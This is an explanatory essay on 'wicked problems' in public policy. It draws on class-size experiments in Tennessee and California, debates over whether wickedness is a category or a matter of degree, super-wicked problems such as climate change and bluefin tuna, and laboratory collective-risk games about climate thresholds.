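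Arrhenius and Roussos argue more broadly that Rittel and Webber took a simplified model of engineering, called it science, and ignored the social sciences altogether. Rittel and Webber claimed that the search for a scientific basis for social policy must fail, which Arrhenius and Roussos think was hardly true even in 1973. The history supports their view. Between 1968 and 1972, while Rittel and Webber were developing their list, researchers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania randomly assigned about 1,300 low-income families to some version of a guaranteed income or to a comparison group, to find out whether the payments would make people work less.

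Random assignment provides an estimate of what would have happened without a programme, which the supporters and critics of the police lacked in Rittel and Webber's crime example. If chance alone decides who gets the programme, the people who get it and those who don't should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. A later difference between the two groups, if it is too large to be due to chance, is the programme's effect.

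Arrhenius and Roussos's main example is the work of Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. In one experiment, in the Indian cities of Mumbai and Vadodara, they and two colleagues randomly chose which classes would get a tutor, a young woman from the neighbourhood who took the pupils furthest behind out of class for two hours a day. Average test scores rose substantially, and almost all of the gain was among the children the tutor taught. Their classmates did not measurably improve, even though their class was smaller for part of the day.

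Farrell and Hooker make a similar case in *Design, Science and Wicked Problems* (2013). They trace all ten properties to three sources: people have limited time and knowledge, the systems they deal with are complex, and defining a problem involves values. Scientists face all three. For example, a team that sends a probe to Saturn gets one attempt, and a laboratory may stop work on a question because its grant has ended. This weakens the contrast between science and planning, but it does not make planning easier. Where a scientific problem allows only one attempt, scientists will have trouble learning from it too.

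Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept of wickedness on philosophical and practical grounds. They argue that the policy sciences already had better accounts of difficult problems, and that what people call wickedness is political distance between the people asking the questions. Officials can make progress by breaking a dispute into smaller questions that have partial answers. *The politicality of problem structuring*, a later paper by Hoppe and Turnbull, draws on the economist Herbert Simon's observation that well-structured problems are usually badly structured ones that specialists have spent years breaking down. On this view a trial only needs to answer a question such as whether pupils learn more in a class of 15 than in a class of 22, and can leave open what schools are for.

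### Tennessee assigns pupils by chance

Researchers had tried for decades to measure the effect of class size by comparing existing schools. These comparisons were hard to interpret because, as the economist Rockoff explains in his history of class-size experiments, class size is related to factors researchers cannot observe, such as how willing parents and the local community are to support education. Combining the studies did not help much either. Krueger's *Economic Considerations and Class Size* shows that, taken together, they link school spending to achievement if each study counts equally, but show no systematic link if each is weighted by the number of estimates it reports.

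Tennessee began a class-size experiment, Project STAR, in the 1985–86 school year, in 79 schools with 328 kindergarten classes. Each school randomly assigned its pupils and teachers to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a teacher's aide, so the comparisons were between children in the same building with the same head teacher. About 11,600 pupils took part over the four years from kindergarten to third grade.

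*Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, Krueger's main analysis of the data, reports that many pupils left and about 10 per cent moved between types of class in the second and third grades. Some parents may have pushed to get their children into a small class, which would bring back the bias that the experiment was meant to remove. Krueger therefore used the original random assignment, which no parent could influence. Suppose that pupils assigned to small classes score 4 points higher on average, but only 90 per cent of them attend one, and 10 per cent of the others get into one anyway. The assignment has then changed the class size of only 80 per cent of the pupils, so the effect on those pupils is 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5 points.

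He found that pupils gained about 4 percentile points in their first year in a small class. The advantage grew by about one point in each later year, and it was larger for Black pupils and for those poor enough to receive free school lunches. Aides made little difference.

Two decades later Chetty, Friedman, Hilger and colleagues (2010) used tax records to follow the same pupils into adulthood, in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*. Pupils from small classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at 20, against a rate of about 26 per cent for the whole group. Their earnings at 27 were not significantly different, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile gain or a loss. Chetty and colleagues also found that the benefits of a better classroom faded from test scores in later grades but reappeared in adult outcomes, which a study ending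 when the pupils were 14 would have missed.

STAR therefore avoided much of the difficulty that property 5 describes. The trial did follow its pupils into their adult lives, as Rittel and Webber said an experimental curriculum would, which allowed Chetty and colleagues to measure its effects. But it involved a small share of Tennessee's children, and those in regular classes lost nothing they would otherwise have had. If small classes had not helped, the state could have dropped the idea cheaply.

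STAR only partly overcame Property 4. Krueger calculated from its results that cutting classes from 22 pupils to 15 would earn an internal rate of return of around 6 per cent, meaning that the later benefits would repay the cost with interest at that annual rate. A legislature could use that figure, but it depends on an assumption about how much more the pupils would earn as adults because of their higher scores. Later earnings data neither confirmed nor refuted that assumption.

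The experiment provided the least evidence on property 7, that every wicked problem is essentially unique. The schools had volunteered, and each needed at least 57 kindergarten pupils, enough for one class of each type, so small rural schools could not join. The results also differed from those of earlier experiments. Rockoff describes many trials from before the Second World War, most of them modest in scale but many carefully designed, which produced little evidence that pupils learn more in smaller classes.

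### California does it everywhere at once

STAR was very influential. By 2005, at least 24 American states had required or encouraged smaller classes (Chingos 2012, *Class Size and Student Outcomes*). The most expensive early programme was California's, which aimed to cut classes in the first four years of school from about 30 pupils to 20. The legislature passed the law in the summer of 1996, and that autumn *Smaller Classes Aim to Launch Early Literacy* (McRobbie 1996) reported that parents and teachers were overjoyed but that schools faced complicated logistics. The state paid schools $650 for each pupil in a smaller class in the first year, and $800 after that (Wexler, Izu and colleagues, *California's Class Size Reduction*). The annual cost rose from roughly $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to Hayward and Kirst (2002), who worked on the evaluation.

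Both programmes cut classes by about a third, but they had no class size in common. STAR's small classes had 13 to 17 pupils and its regular ones had 22 to 25, so the experiment did not test classes of 20 or 30. Anyone who used it to predict California's results had to assume that losing one pupil had the same benefit at every class size.

Hiring was a bigger difference between Tennessee and California. A school with 600 pupils needs 20 teachers for classes of 30, but 30 teachers for classes of 20. California therefore needed 50 per cent more teachers in the grades concerned, and nearly every district wanted them at the same time. The share of teachers in those grades without full credentials rose from about 2 per cent to more than 10 per cent within a few years. Tennessee's 79 schools had needed only a handful of extra staff, so the experiment did not reveal this problem.

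Suppose a smaller class raises a pupil's score by 4 points, and having an untrained newcomer instead of an experienced teacher lowers it by 5. If the proportion of newcomers in a school rises by 20 percentage points, the average loss is 1 point and the net gain is 3. If it rises by 60 percentage points, the net gain is only 1. In either school, a child who has a newcomer instead of an experienced teacher ends up a point worse off, despite the smaller class.

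The results followed this pattern, as far as anyone could measure them. Jepsen and Rivkin (2002), in *Class Size Reduction, Teacher Quality, and Academic Achievement in California Public Elementary Schools*, found that smaller classes raised third-grade scores, other things being equal. The loss of teacher quality cancelled part of that gain, and all of it in some schools with mostly Black pupils. The Public Policy Institute of California (2002), which published their work, reported that pupils in Los Angeles seemed to benefit little and that some may have done worse. In the next five largest districts, including San Diego and Fresno, the gains were larger than in the state as a whole. The same law therefore had quite different effects in cities a few hours' drive apart, roughly as Rittel and Webber's subway example predicts.

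The final report of the official evaluation, *What We Have Learned About Class Size Reduction in California* (edited by Bohrnstedt and Stecher, 2002), could not establish even the average effect of smaller classes on achievement. Scores had risen across the state, but the size of the rise did not track the spread of smaller classes. Nearly every school had joined within a few years, leaving few for comparison, and California had given no common statewide test between 1994 and 1998, so there was no baseline. The consortium of research organisations that did the evaluation stopped work when its contract ended, with the main question still open, which illustrates property 2.

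The state could have avoided much of this. In his foreword to Jepsen and Rivkin's report, David Lyon, president of the Public Policy Institute of California, wrote that the state could learn a lot by trying such changes in a limited number of districts first. If the state had chosen by lottery which districts would start in 1996 and which in 1998, it would have had a comparison group of California schools competing for the same teachers. The hiring problem would probably still have appeared in the first districts, but in a milder form because fewer districts would have been recruiting.

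Contrary to Property 10, the lawmakers responsible faced no obvious penalty for the disappointing result. Smaller classes were popular, and Chingos notes that lawmakers were happy to benefit from that support for as long as tax revenues allowed. The psychologist Donald Campbell had argued in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that officials who have staked their reputation on a particular reform cannot risk finding out that it failed. He wanted them to commit publicly to solving the problem, and to say that they would try another remedy if the first did not work. So planners' liability depends partly on what they promised, and it can discourage them from gathering evidence as easily as it can encourage them to take care.

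### How much evidence each case allows

Policies differ in how easily they can be reversed, how long their effects take to appear and how well their results transfer from one place to another, and the evidence a government can hope to get from trying them differs too.

| | Easier case | Harder case | Evidence available in the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | A school can go back to larger classes next year | A freeway has replaced a neighbourhood | Experience of cities that built one earlier; building in stages |
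| Delay | Reading scores at the end of the year | Earnings 25 years later | Early results that have predicted later ones before, with continued follow-up |
| Transfer | Another school in the same district | A whole state hiring at once | Trials in several unlike districts, run by the agency that would run the full programme |

A policy can become easier or harder to reverse after it starts. California partly retreated from its class-size law during the 2009 budget crisis, when the legislature let districts keep most of the money even if classes went above 20 students. Many classes grew again. Lack of money forced the change, and evidence about achievement had little to do with it.

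Researchers can test whether a policy that worked in one setting will work in another. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) did so in Kenya with a programme that had raised test scores in earlier trials by giving schools an extra teacher on a short contract. They assigned some schools to a version run by a charity and others to a version run by the government. Scores rose under the charity but not under the government. The decisive difference that Rittel and Webber warned about was present here and had something to do with who ran the programme.

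Even after a government has adopted a policy everywhere, it can sometimes find a comparison. Florida's voters capped class sizes in 2002, and Chingos compared districts that had to shrink their classes with districts that already met the cap and received similar funding to spend as they chose. The required cuts had little effect, if any. This comparison is weaker than random assignment because the two groups of districts already differed, but Chingos could adjust for their earlier trends in achievement, which was impossible in California because of its missing tests.

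Whether a trial is worth the wait depends partly on how long the policy will matter. Suppose a reform costs $1 billion a year and is equally likely to bring annual benefits of $2 billion or $0.4 billion. Adopting it permanently at once would gain an average of $0.2 billion a year. A two-year trial would gain almost nothing while it lasts, but the state would then adopt the reform only if it brings the larger benefit, for an average gain of $0.5 billion a year. Over *N* years, the average total gain in billions of dollars is 0.2*N* from immediate adoption and 0.5(*N* − 2) from starting with a trial, so the trial is better if the policy will matter for more than about three and a third years. Over ten years, starting with a trial gains $4 billion on average, compared with $2 billion from immediate adoption.

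A state could do better still by adopting the reform everywhere and cancelling it after two years if it fails, but only if it can tell that the reform has failed and is willing to cancel it. California could not tell whether its reform had failed, and popular programmes are hard to cancel. If the chance to act will close in three years, the harm from waiting for the trial outweighs the value of what the state would learn, and the state should go ahead on the evidence it already has.

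## Whether wicked problems form a distinct class

Rittel and Webber's category includes both class sizes and freeways, although a change in class size is much easier to reverse than a freeway. Most later writers have agreed that wicked problems are a distinct class that officials must learn to recognise, because ordinary methods of analysis fail on them. If wickedness is only a matter of degree, the label "wicked" is much less useful for deciding how to study a problem.

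### How the label spread

Lönngren and van Poeck (2020), in *Wicked problems: a mapping review of the literature*, searched the Scopus index and found that fewer than ten papers a year used the term "wicked problems" between 1973 and 2001, but more than 200 a year did by 2017. The index also grew in that period, but by far less than twentyfold. From 1,547 titles they took 100 at random and added every one with at least ten citations. They sorted 201 abstracts and then read 55 papers in full. For 19 of the 55, the abstract had not made clear to them how wicked problems related to the paper's subject.

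The term "wicked problem" had no shared meaning across the 55 papers. Some scholars treated wicked problems as a kind of thing that exists whether or not anyone notices it, others used the term as a way of describing a situation, and many did not say which they meant. The confusion extends to well-known papers, since Lönngren and van Poeck deliberately included the 20 most cited.

Governments adopted the term too. In *Tackling Wicked Problems* (2007), the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal civil service, told managers that climate change, obesity, Indigenous disadvantage and land degradation were wicked problems. It recommended working across departments, involving citizens and accepting that some policies would fail. Quebec's public health institute, INSPQ, published a fact sheet, *Wicked problems and public policy*, partly because people in public health were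 unsure whether "wicked" meant anything more than "complex".

The Australian paper suggests why they were unsure. The commission used "wicked" "as a crossword puzzle addict or mathematician would use it", to mean highly resistant to resolution. But a crossword has a complete statement and a solution anyone can check, so even the hardest one is tame by Rittel and Webber's definition. The commission also added features of its own, such as the need to change people's behaviour and a long record of failed policies.

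The paper is also inconsistent about framing. The commission wrote that no one version of a wicked problem is verifiably right, but also that it is "clear" that the motivation and behaviour of individuals and communities are central to overcoming Indigenous disadvantage. That is a contested framing, since others blame the disadvantage on dispossession or poor public services.

### All ten properties at once

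The political scientist B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that the term "wicked problem" had become an academic fad, and admitted that he had joined in. He applied a strict rule associated with the theorist Giovanni Sartori, under which a case belongs to a category only if it has every property in the definition. Sartori used the term "conceptual stretching" for applying a category to more and more cases without revising its definition. Under the strict rule, a wicked problem must have all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties, and Peters thought that few of the problems usually called wicked would qualify.

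His example was food policy, which he had called a wicked problem in an article three years earlier. He now doubted that it had property 1, the lack of a definitive formulation. People disagree about genetically modified crops and how strictly to regulate food safety, but he thought the underlying question was clear: how to grow enough safe and nutritious food for a growing population. He also doubted property 3, because there is a "true" solution when people have enough to eat. He conceded that others might judge differently, since quantity can conflict with quality and some people want food grown locally. Nobody had written coding rules, meaning instructions that would lead two people to the same verdict on whether a problem has a given property.

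Peters's verdict on property 1 shows how much those rules matter. "Growing enough food" is already a frame, and sometimes a misleading one. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply during the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people, was not much lower than usual, and that labourers starved because the price of rice had risen much faster than their wages. An official who accepted Peters's formulation would have tried to increase the harvest, while one who accepted Sen's would have distributed money or rice. Food policy may therefore have property 1 after all.

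The strict rule would also leave few wicked problems even if every property were common. Suppose that each property holds for 80 per cent of policy problems, independently of the others. The share with all ten is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Some writers use shorter lists. The climate scientist Curry (2012), in *Messes and super wicked problems*, reproduced one with six properties, which would raise the share to 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. In practice some properties go together, since a problem with several explanations is usually hard to define, so the true shares would be higher. But the number of problems counted as wicked would still depend on how many properties a writer chose to list.

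Peters also argued the converse, that many routine problems have some of the ten properties. Engineers know how to build a road, for example, but traffic tends to grow until it fills the new road, so building it may not cure the congestion. He considered looser rules for what is wicked, such as counting any problem that resembles the original idea closely enough, or any problem without a clear solution. The second rule would include most of what governments do.

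He also wondered whether the properties might form what survey researchers call a Guttman scale. Any problem that has one of the rarer properties on such a scale also has all the more common ones, so a single score shows which properties it has. The freeway and drug cases do not fit this pattern, because each has a property that the other largely lacks. The planners of Boston's Central Artery agreed that their problem was traffic, but the city lived with the result for more than forty years. Oregon reversed its drug law after three and a half years, without ever agreeing on what the problem was. A single score would not show this difference or the evidence each government needed. Boston needed to study cities that had already built such roads, and Oregon needed several measures of success.

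### What the experts said

Peters had questions added to an international survey of specialists in politics and government, run by the Quality of Government Institute at the University of Gothenburg. The experts rated how wicked, or at least how difficult to manage, they considered environmental problems, social policy problems and policy-making in general. The averages were around 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The experts did not consider environmental problems harder than social ones, although climate change is the standard example of a wicked problem, and their answers did not differ significantly between regions of the world.

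These averages are weak evidence for either side. An average of 4.5 could result from nearly everyone choosing 4 or 5, or from half choosing 7 and half choosing 2. The category "environmental problems" also covers both litter and climate change. Peters knew that respondents might read "wicked" as "difficult", and proposed giving half of a later sample a short description of the concept and the other half none, to see whether their answers differed.

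Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts about the attributes of wicked problems. The experts thought that few problems, if any, had all of them. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept does not work as a strict category, although knowing which attributes a problem has can still help in designing a response. The survey supports Peters's 2017 argument, but it recorded experts' perceptions. Without coding rules, two experts who disagree about whether poverty is "essentially unique" may disagree about poverty or only about what "unique" means.

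### Wickedness as a matter of degree

The main attempt to repair the concept treats wickedness as a matter of degree. Head (2008), in *Wicked Problems in Public Policy*, had already asked whether such problems differ in nature from more routine ones, and he proposed a scale on which problems become wicked as they approach the extremes of complexity, uncertainty and disagreement among the people involved. Turnbull and Hoppe, who reject the concept, would still keep the idea that some problems are more disputed than others.

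The Australian commission had also written of a continuum, and gave tobacco control as an example. In the 1970s smoking was part of ordinary Australian life, the tobacco industry denied that its product was addictive, and many scientists and some governments were ambivalent. Thirty years later most people accepted that smoking was harmful and that the state could tax it, restrict it and pay for help in quitting. The commission attributed the change to stronger medical evidence, public campaigns and countries sharing measures with each other. Some parts of the problem were still wicked, such as the high smoking rates among Indigenous people and people with a mental illness.

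Tobacco is a difficult case for Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*. They set out to show that scientific and technical problems can be as wicked as social ones, and that more information does not tame them. They used three cases:

- **Climate change.** Scientists nearly all agree that human activity is warming the planet, yet international agreements have been weak and emissions policies have collapsed in partisan disputes, as one did in Australia.
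- **Genetically modified food.** American and European regulators had the same science. The European Union effectively restricted imports from 1999 to 2010, although its own scientists had found no serious risk to health. American regulators often left farmers free to grow pesticide-producing crops in ways that could breed resistant insects, against the warnings of environmental experts.
- **Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking.** Drillers force liquid into shale to release gas, a technique that helped raise estimates of recoverable gas in the United States by 35 per cent between 2006 and 2009. Quebec and some Australian states responded to fears about drinking water and earthquakes by halting it.

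Newman and Head concluded that no sharp line separates social problems from technical ones, and that all policy problems have wicked tendencies. Their cases are good evidence for the first claim but cannot support the second, because Newman and Head chose three well-known controversies. Lead in petrol was just as technical, and blood tests did narrow that dispute. In the European case, scientists had given a fairly clear answer to a clear question about health, and politicians chose a different policy. That shows that governments can disregard evidence, which they may also do with tame problems. Newman and Head do allow that knowledge can change public attitudes over many years, which is a fair description of what happened with tobacco.

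Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, proposed sorting problems by how wicked they are. They objected to treating wicked problems as complex and indivisible, and to counting only complete transformation as success. They suggested instead judging a policy by whether it has made progress. By that standard Australian tobacco control succeeded, although people still smoke.

Alford and Head sort problems on a three-by-three grid. One axis is whether decision makers know both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The other is how knowledge and interests are spread among the people involved. In the easiest case, people share their knowledge and have compatible interests. In the middle case, their knowledge is scattered but they broadly agree or do not mind. In the hardest, both knowledge and interests are divided. Within the grid, six conditions make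 a problem more wicked, and lead in petrol and illegal drugs differ on nearly all of them.

| Condition | Lead in petrol, United States, mid-1980s | Illegal drugs, Oregon, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural complexity | Low: one additive, which a limited number of refiners put in | High: many drugs and routes of supply, and addiction weakens the effect of penalties |
| Hidden or unknowable facts | Few: laboratories can measure lead in blood and petrol | Many: the trade is illegal, so those who know most conceal it |
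| Scattered knowledge | Little: officials had both the blood tests and the figures on petrol | Much: police, clinics and users each know a part |
| Distorted attention | Some: refiners pointed to paint, food and water | Much: seizures, deaths and disorder each dominate one frame |
| Conflicting interests | Strong: refiners paid and children benefited | Strong: users, their families, neighbours and police want different things |
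| Unbalanced power | Some: refiners had influence, but one agency set the limit for all | Marked: users have little political influence |

Drugs belong in the most wicked square of the grid. Lead is harder to place. After the national blood survey, the problem and the solution were both clear, but the grid has no natural position for disputes between people who agree on the facts but want different things. The six conditions handle this better because they treat knowledge and interests separately. In 1975, before the survey, lead would have been in a different square, so a good study can change a problem's position, although it cannot remove the conflict of interests.

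Parts of a problem may also belong in different squares. How to treat heroin dependence is a much tamer question than what to do about drugs, because trials of methadone give a clear answer to part of it. A newer typology by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco, described in ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026), separates how complex the system is from how much the people involved disagree, with examples from a single pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people in a lockdown was fairly tame. Allocating hospital resources needed complicated modelling but caused less conflict, while rules on remote work were simple to model but divisive. Protecting the public's mental health was both complex and divisive.

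None of these typologies has coding rules of the kind Peters wanted, so two officials could still disagree about whether knowledge is "scattered" or power "unbalanced". But they would be disagreeing about something specific that they could check. Alford and Head also match types of collaboration to types of problem, which goes against Rittel and Webber's claim that no principles of solution fit a whole class of wicked problems. The typology does not establish whether these matches work, which is an empirical question.

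### Whether "super wicked" does better

Peters thought super-wicked problems were more clearly a distinct category, mainly because of the two features that concern time. Most of the four super-wicked features are also easier to check than the original ten properties of wicked problems. For example, one can find out whether any institution has the power to bind all the countries that emit greenhouse gases, but nobody has a test for essential uniqueness.

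The four features, however, describe the circumstances in which people have to act, not how well they understand the problem. Levin and colleagues added them to Rittel and Webber's ten, so that every super-wicked problem would also be wicked. But nothing in the four features requires the ten. Their account of climate change takes its goal from climate science: emissions must peak and fall in time to prevent the worst harm. Once that goal is fixed, the problem comes close to having a definition (how to bring emissions down fast enough) and a test (whether they have come down). People can therefore face a super-wicked problem while largely agreeing on what it is.

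Newman and Head would disagree, because they hold that climate change is still a poorly defined policy problem even though scientists agree about the warming. They note that some people worry about farming, others about the economy or the populations of small islands, and that nobody has settled whether local, national or international bodies should be responsible. But all of those harms would be smaller if emissions fell, so people can agree on the goal of cutting emissions without ranking them. The question of who is responsible concerns authority, which Levin and colleagues already count as a separate feature of super-wicked problems.

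The Australian commission's account of the climate debate raises a more serious difficulty. The commission described three stories from the scholars Michael Thompson and Marco Verweij. In one, wasteful consumption in rich countries is to blame. In another, the fault lies in the lack of global planning. In the third, the danger is exaggerated, and markets and technology will cope. The first two lead to different remedies but share the goal of cutting emissions. People who believe the third reject that goal, and such people have held power in several countries.

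Scientists can estimate the damage at 1.5 and at 2 degrees of warming, but how much damage to accept, and so what goal to set, is partly a value judgement. Small island states had to press for the lower figure to appear in the 2015 Paris Agreement. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, Arrhenius and Roussos add that technical choices matter. Climate modellers disagree about equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a higher value means that the world can emit less before it passes a given limit. So the definition of climate change is partly disputed, but much less so than the definition of poverty or the drug problem. Nearly every government accepted the Paris goals, and the arguments since have mostly been about who should do what.

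Street crime, an example from Rittel and Webber, is wicked without being super-wicked. People disagree about its causes, but there is no date after which it is too late to act, and a city council can act without waiting for other cities.

Atlantic bluefin tuna was nearly the reverse case. By the 2000s scientists agreed that boats were catching too many, and counts of the stock would show whether a remedy had worked. But the stock was shrinking, and the countries negotiating the catch limits were those whose fleets caught the tuna. Their international commission could not bind a member that formally objected to a limit. In 2006 it set a 2007 limit of 29,500 tonnes for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, although its scientists had advised about 15,000. The governments knew the danger but put off the cuts. After they reduced the limit to less than half the 2007 level, the stock recovered.

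The tuna case had all four super-wicked features but hardly any dispute about how to define the problem, so super-wicked problems are not a subset of wicked ones. Scholars have also begun to use "super wicked" more loosely, as happened with "wicked". They now apply it to pandemics and to water pollution, even though a polluted river often lies within one country that has a regulator.

The distinction affects which research is worth funding. When people cannot agree on what a problem is, as with drugs, studies that measure several outcomes may show them which of their disagreements are factual. In 2006, the fishing nations lacked evidence about which limits their rivals would keep to and how anyone would catch cheaters. More proof that the tuna were declining would have added little.

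## Acting on evidence when no authority can bind everyone

The countries that overfished bluefin tuna put off acting on evidence they accepted, because each would have borne the full loss from catching less but shared the gain with every rival fleet. Within one country, a legislature can end such a stalemate by making a rule and fining anyone who breaks it. In super-wicked problems, this option is weaker or unavailable because central authority is weak or absent and those seeking a solution also cause the problem.

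### Why agreed evidence may change nothing

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) show the difficulty with a ten-player game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Each player can buy up to ten chips, which stand for cheap cuts in emissions, at €0.10 each. Every chip pays €0.05 to each of the ten players, so it is worth €0.50 to the group. If everybody buys ten chips, each player spends €1 and receives €5, a gain of €4. A player who buys none while the other nine buy ten spends nothing and gains €4.50. Buying none leaves a player better off however many chips the others buy. Self-interested players therefore buy none, although all of them know that they could each have gained €4.

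Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The players agree on the facts and on what would be best for the group, so a more accurate study of what chips are worth would not lead them to buy more. They need a penalty for buying none, or a way to make their own purchases depend on everyone else's.

The dilemma is sharper when the people who want a solution also cause the problem. The United States Environmental Protection Agency cut the lead in petrol by regulating a limited number of refiners. Levin and colleagues point out that climate change has no such separate group to regulate. A government that wanted to cut emissions quickly would have to restrict its own voters and employers, who would also have to approve the restrictions. *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the same feature in COVID-19. Almost nobody wanted the disease to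 spread, but people benefit from the travel, trade and company that spread it, and may continue them even when they know the risk.

The overlap also helps, because a country that emits greenhouse gases suffers part of the damage, whereas a factory upstream may suffer nothing from the waste it puts in a river. In the chip game, each buyer gets back half the price of a chip. If three players formed a bloc and pooled their costs and gains, a chip would cost the bloc 10 cents and return 15, so the bloc would buy chips whatever the others did. This may help explain why the European Union has done more about emissions than its smaller members would probably have done alone.

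### The arithmetic of a shared catastrophe

Climate scientists also warn of thresholds beyond which damage could be sudden and irreversible, and fear of crossing one might change each party's incentives. In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with the first collective-risk experiment, a laboratory game in which group members risk losing their money unless together they contribute enough.

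They put students into 30 groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability *p* that they knew from the start.

A fair share of the target is €20. If everyone gives that much, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €40(1 − *p*) on average.

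| Probability of loss, *p* | Expected money if nobody gives | Money if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.5 | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.1 | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Giving is worse than keeping the money when the risk is 0.1 and no better when it is 0.5, so the failures in those groups are unsurprising. At 0.9, giving is worth five times as much as not giving if the others give too, yet half of the groups failed. A player who expects nothing from the others should still give nothing, because one person's €40 cannot reach €120. Since the players agree about the danger and the remedy, they can fail only if they don't trust each other.

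The groups that failed when the risk of loss was 0.9 missed the target narrowly. Suppose a group has collected €112 with one round left, and each player has about €21. If two players give €4 each, the group will reach the target and those two will keep about €17. If the group misses the target, each player will be left with about €2 on average. But each of the six can hope that two of the others will pay.

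### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would keep them safe. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for the climate, so Barrett and Dannenberg added a catastrophe to their chip game and varied what the players knew about it. Players could also buy up to ten expensive chips at €1 each, which stood for costly measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each player lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. A fair share was 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, which cost €6 in total. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge to buy a certain number of chips.

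In an experiment in Magdeburg, Germany, 400 students played in groups of ten, and each group had to buy enough chips to reach a threshold or suffer a catastrophe that cost its players money. Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold, 150 chips, and the size of the loss avoided the catastrophe. So did all ten groups that knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked the number after everyone had bought. All 20 suffered the catastrophe. In the ten of these groups that knew the size of the loss, players proposed a group total of 166 chips on average and pledged nearly 16 each, more than the players who knew the threshold, but they bought only about 77 per group, about half of what they had pledged.

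The difference comes from how much one more chip is worth to its buyer. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That is worth 1 per cent of €15, or €0.15, to the buyer. Every chip also pays €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 to a buyer who spent €1 on it. It returns €2 to the whole group, so the players would do best to buy all 200 chips together, but none has a selfish reason to buy an expensive one.

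Suppose instead that the threshold lies between 145 and 155. Each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.55 to the buyer, more than the chip costs. Buying the chip is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with narrower ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed.

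In this game, a research programme that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a major scientific achievement, but each player would still be better off not buying. The dividing line depends on the size of the loss and the price of the chips. If the loss were €100, the line would be about 105 chips, and buying would make sense even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, provided that the others were buying too. The same would be true if the price of the expensive chips fell below 20 cents. So evidence that a catastrophe would be far worse than people thought could matter, and so could cheaper technology.

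### How well the result has held up

Barrett and Dannenberg's players bought chips only once and learned nothing new about the threshold, whereas governments meet every year and learn as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore returned to a ten-round game, with 240 people in Australia in groups of six. Each person started with $40, and everyone lost 90 per cent of what they had left if their group contributed less than the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through the game, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

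| Experiment | What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
| | 150 chips, with the size of the loss uncertain | 10 of 10 |
| | 100 to 200 chips | 0 of 20 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | 145 to 155 chips | 4 of 10 for certain |
| | 140 to 160, or 135 to 165 chips | 0 of 20 |
| Hurlstone and colleagues, 2025 | $120 | 9 of 10 |
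| | $0 to $240 | 3 of 10 |
| | $0 to $240, narrowed to $84–156 | 4 of 10 |
| | $0 to $240, narrowed to $108–132 | 7 of 10 |

For the uncertain groups in the last experiment, the table shows how many gave at least $120, the middle of the range. The pattern matches the earlier one, but cooperation fell less. Groups that never learned the threshold still gave $101 on average, compared with $119 in the groups that knew it. The number of groups giving at least $120 rose from three to seven with the narrow warning, but the increase was not statistically significant with only ten groups of each kind. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe, although that was just $22 a player.

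Other experiments have varied the players' wealth and what they can tell each other. Hurlstone and colleagues describe one by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which three players in each group of six had to give the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Once the players could choose, the three who were still rich continued to give less than the others. Allowing everyone to announce pledges made success much more likely, because the rich could signal that they would make up the difference. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), communication again improved results, but committed free riders ignored it. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports that poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the effort in a version of Milinski's game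 with unequal starting sums.

These games are in some ways easier than the real problem. The groups are small, everyone understands the rules, and the players who pay avoid the loss themselves a few minutes later. Climate policy involves nearly 200 governments, and many of the people who would benefit are not yet born. If groups of ten students fail under such favourable conditions, the threat of a distant and uncertain threshold by itself is unlikely to make governments cooperate.

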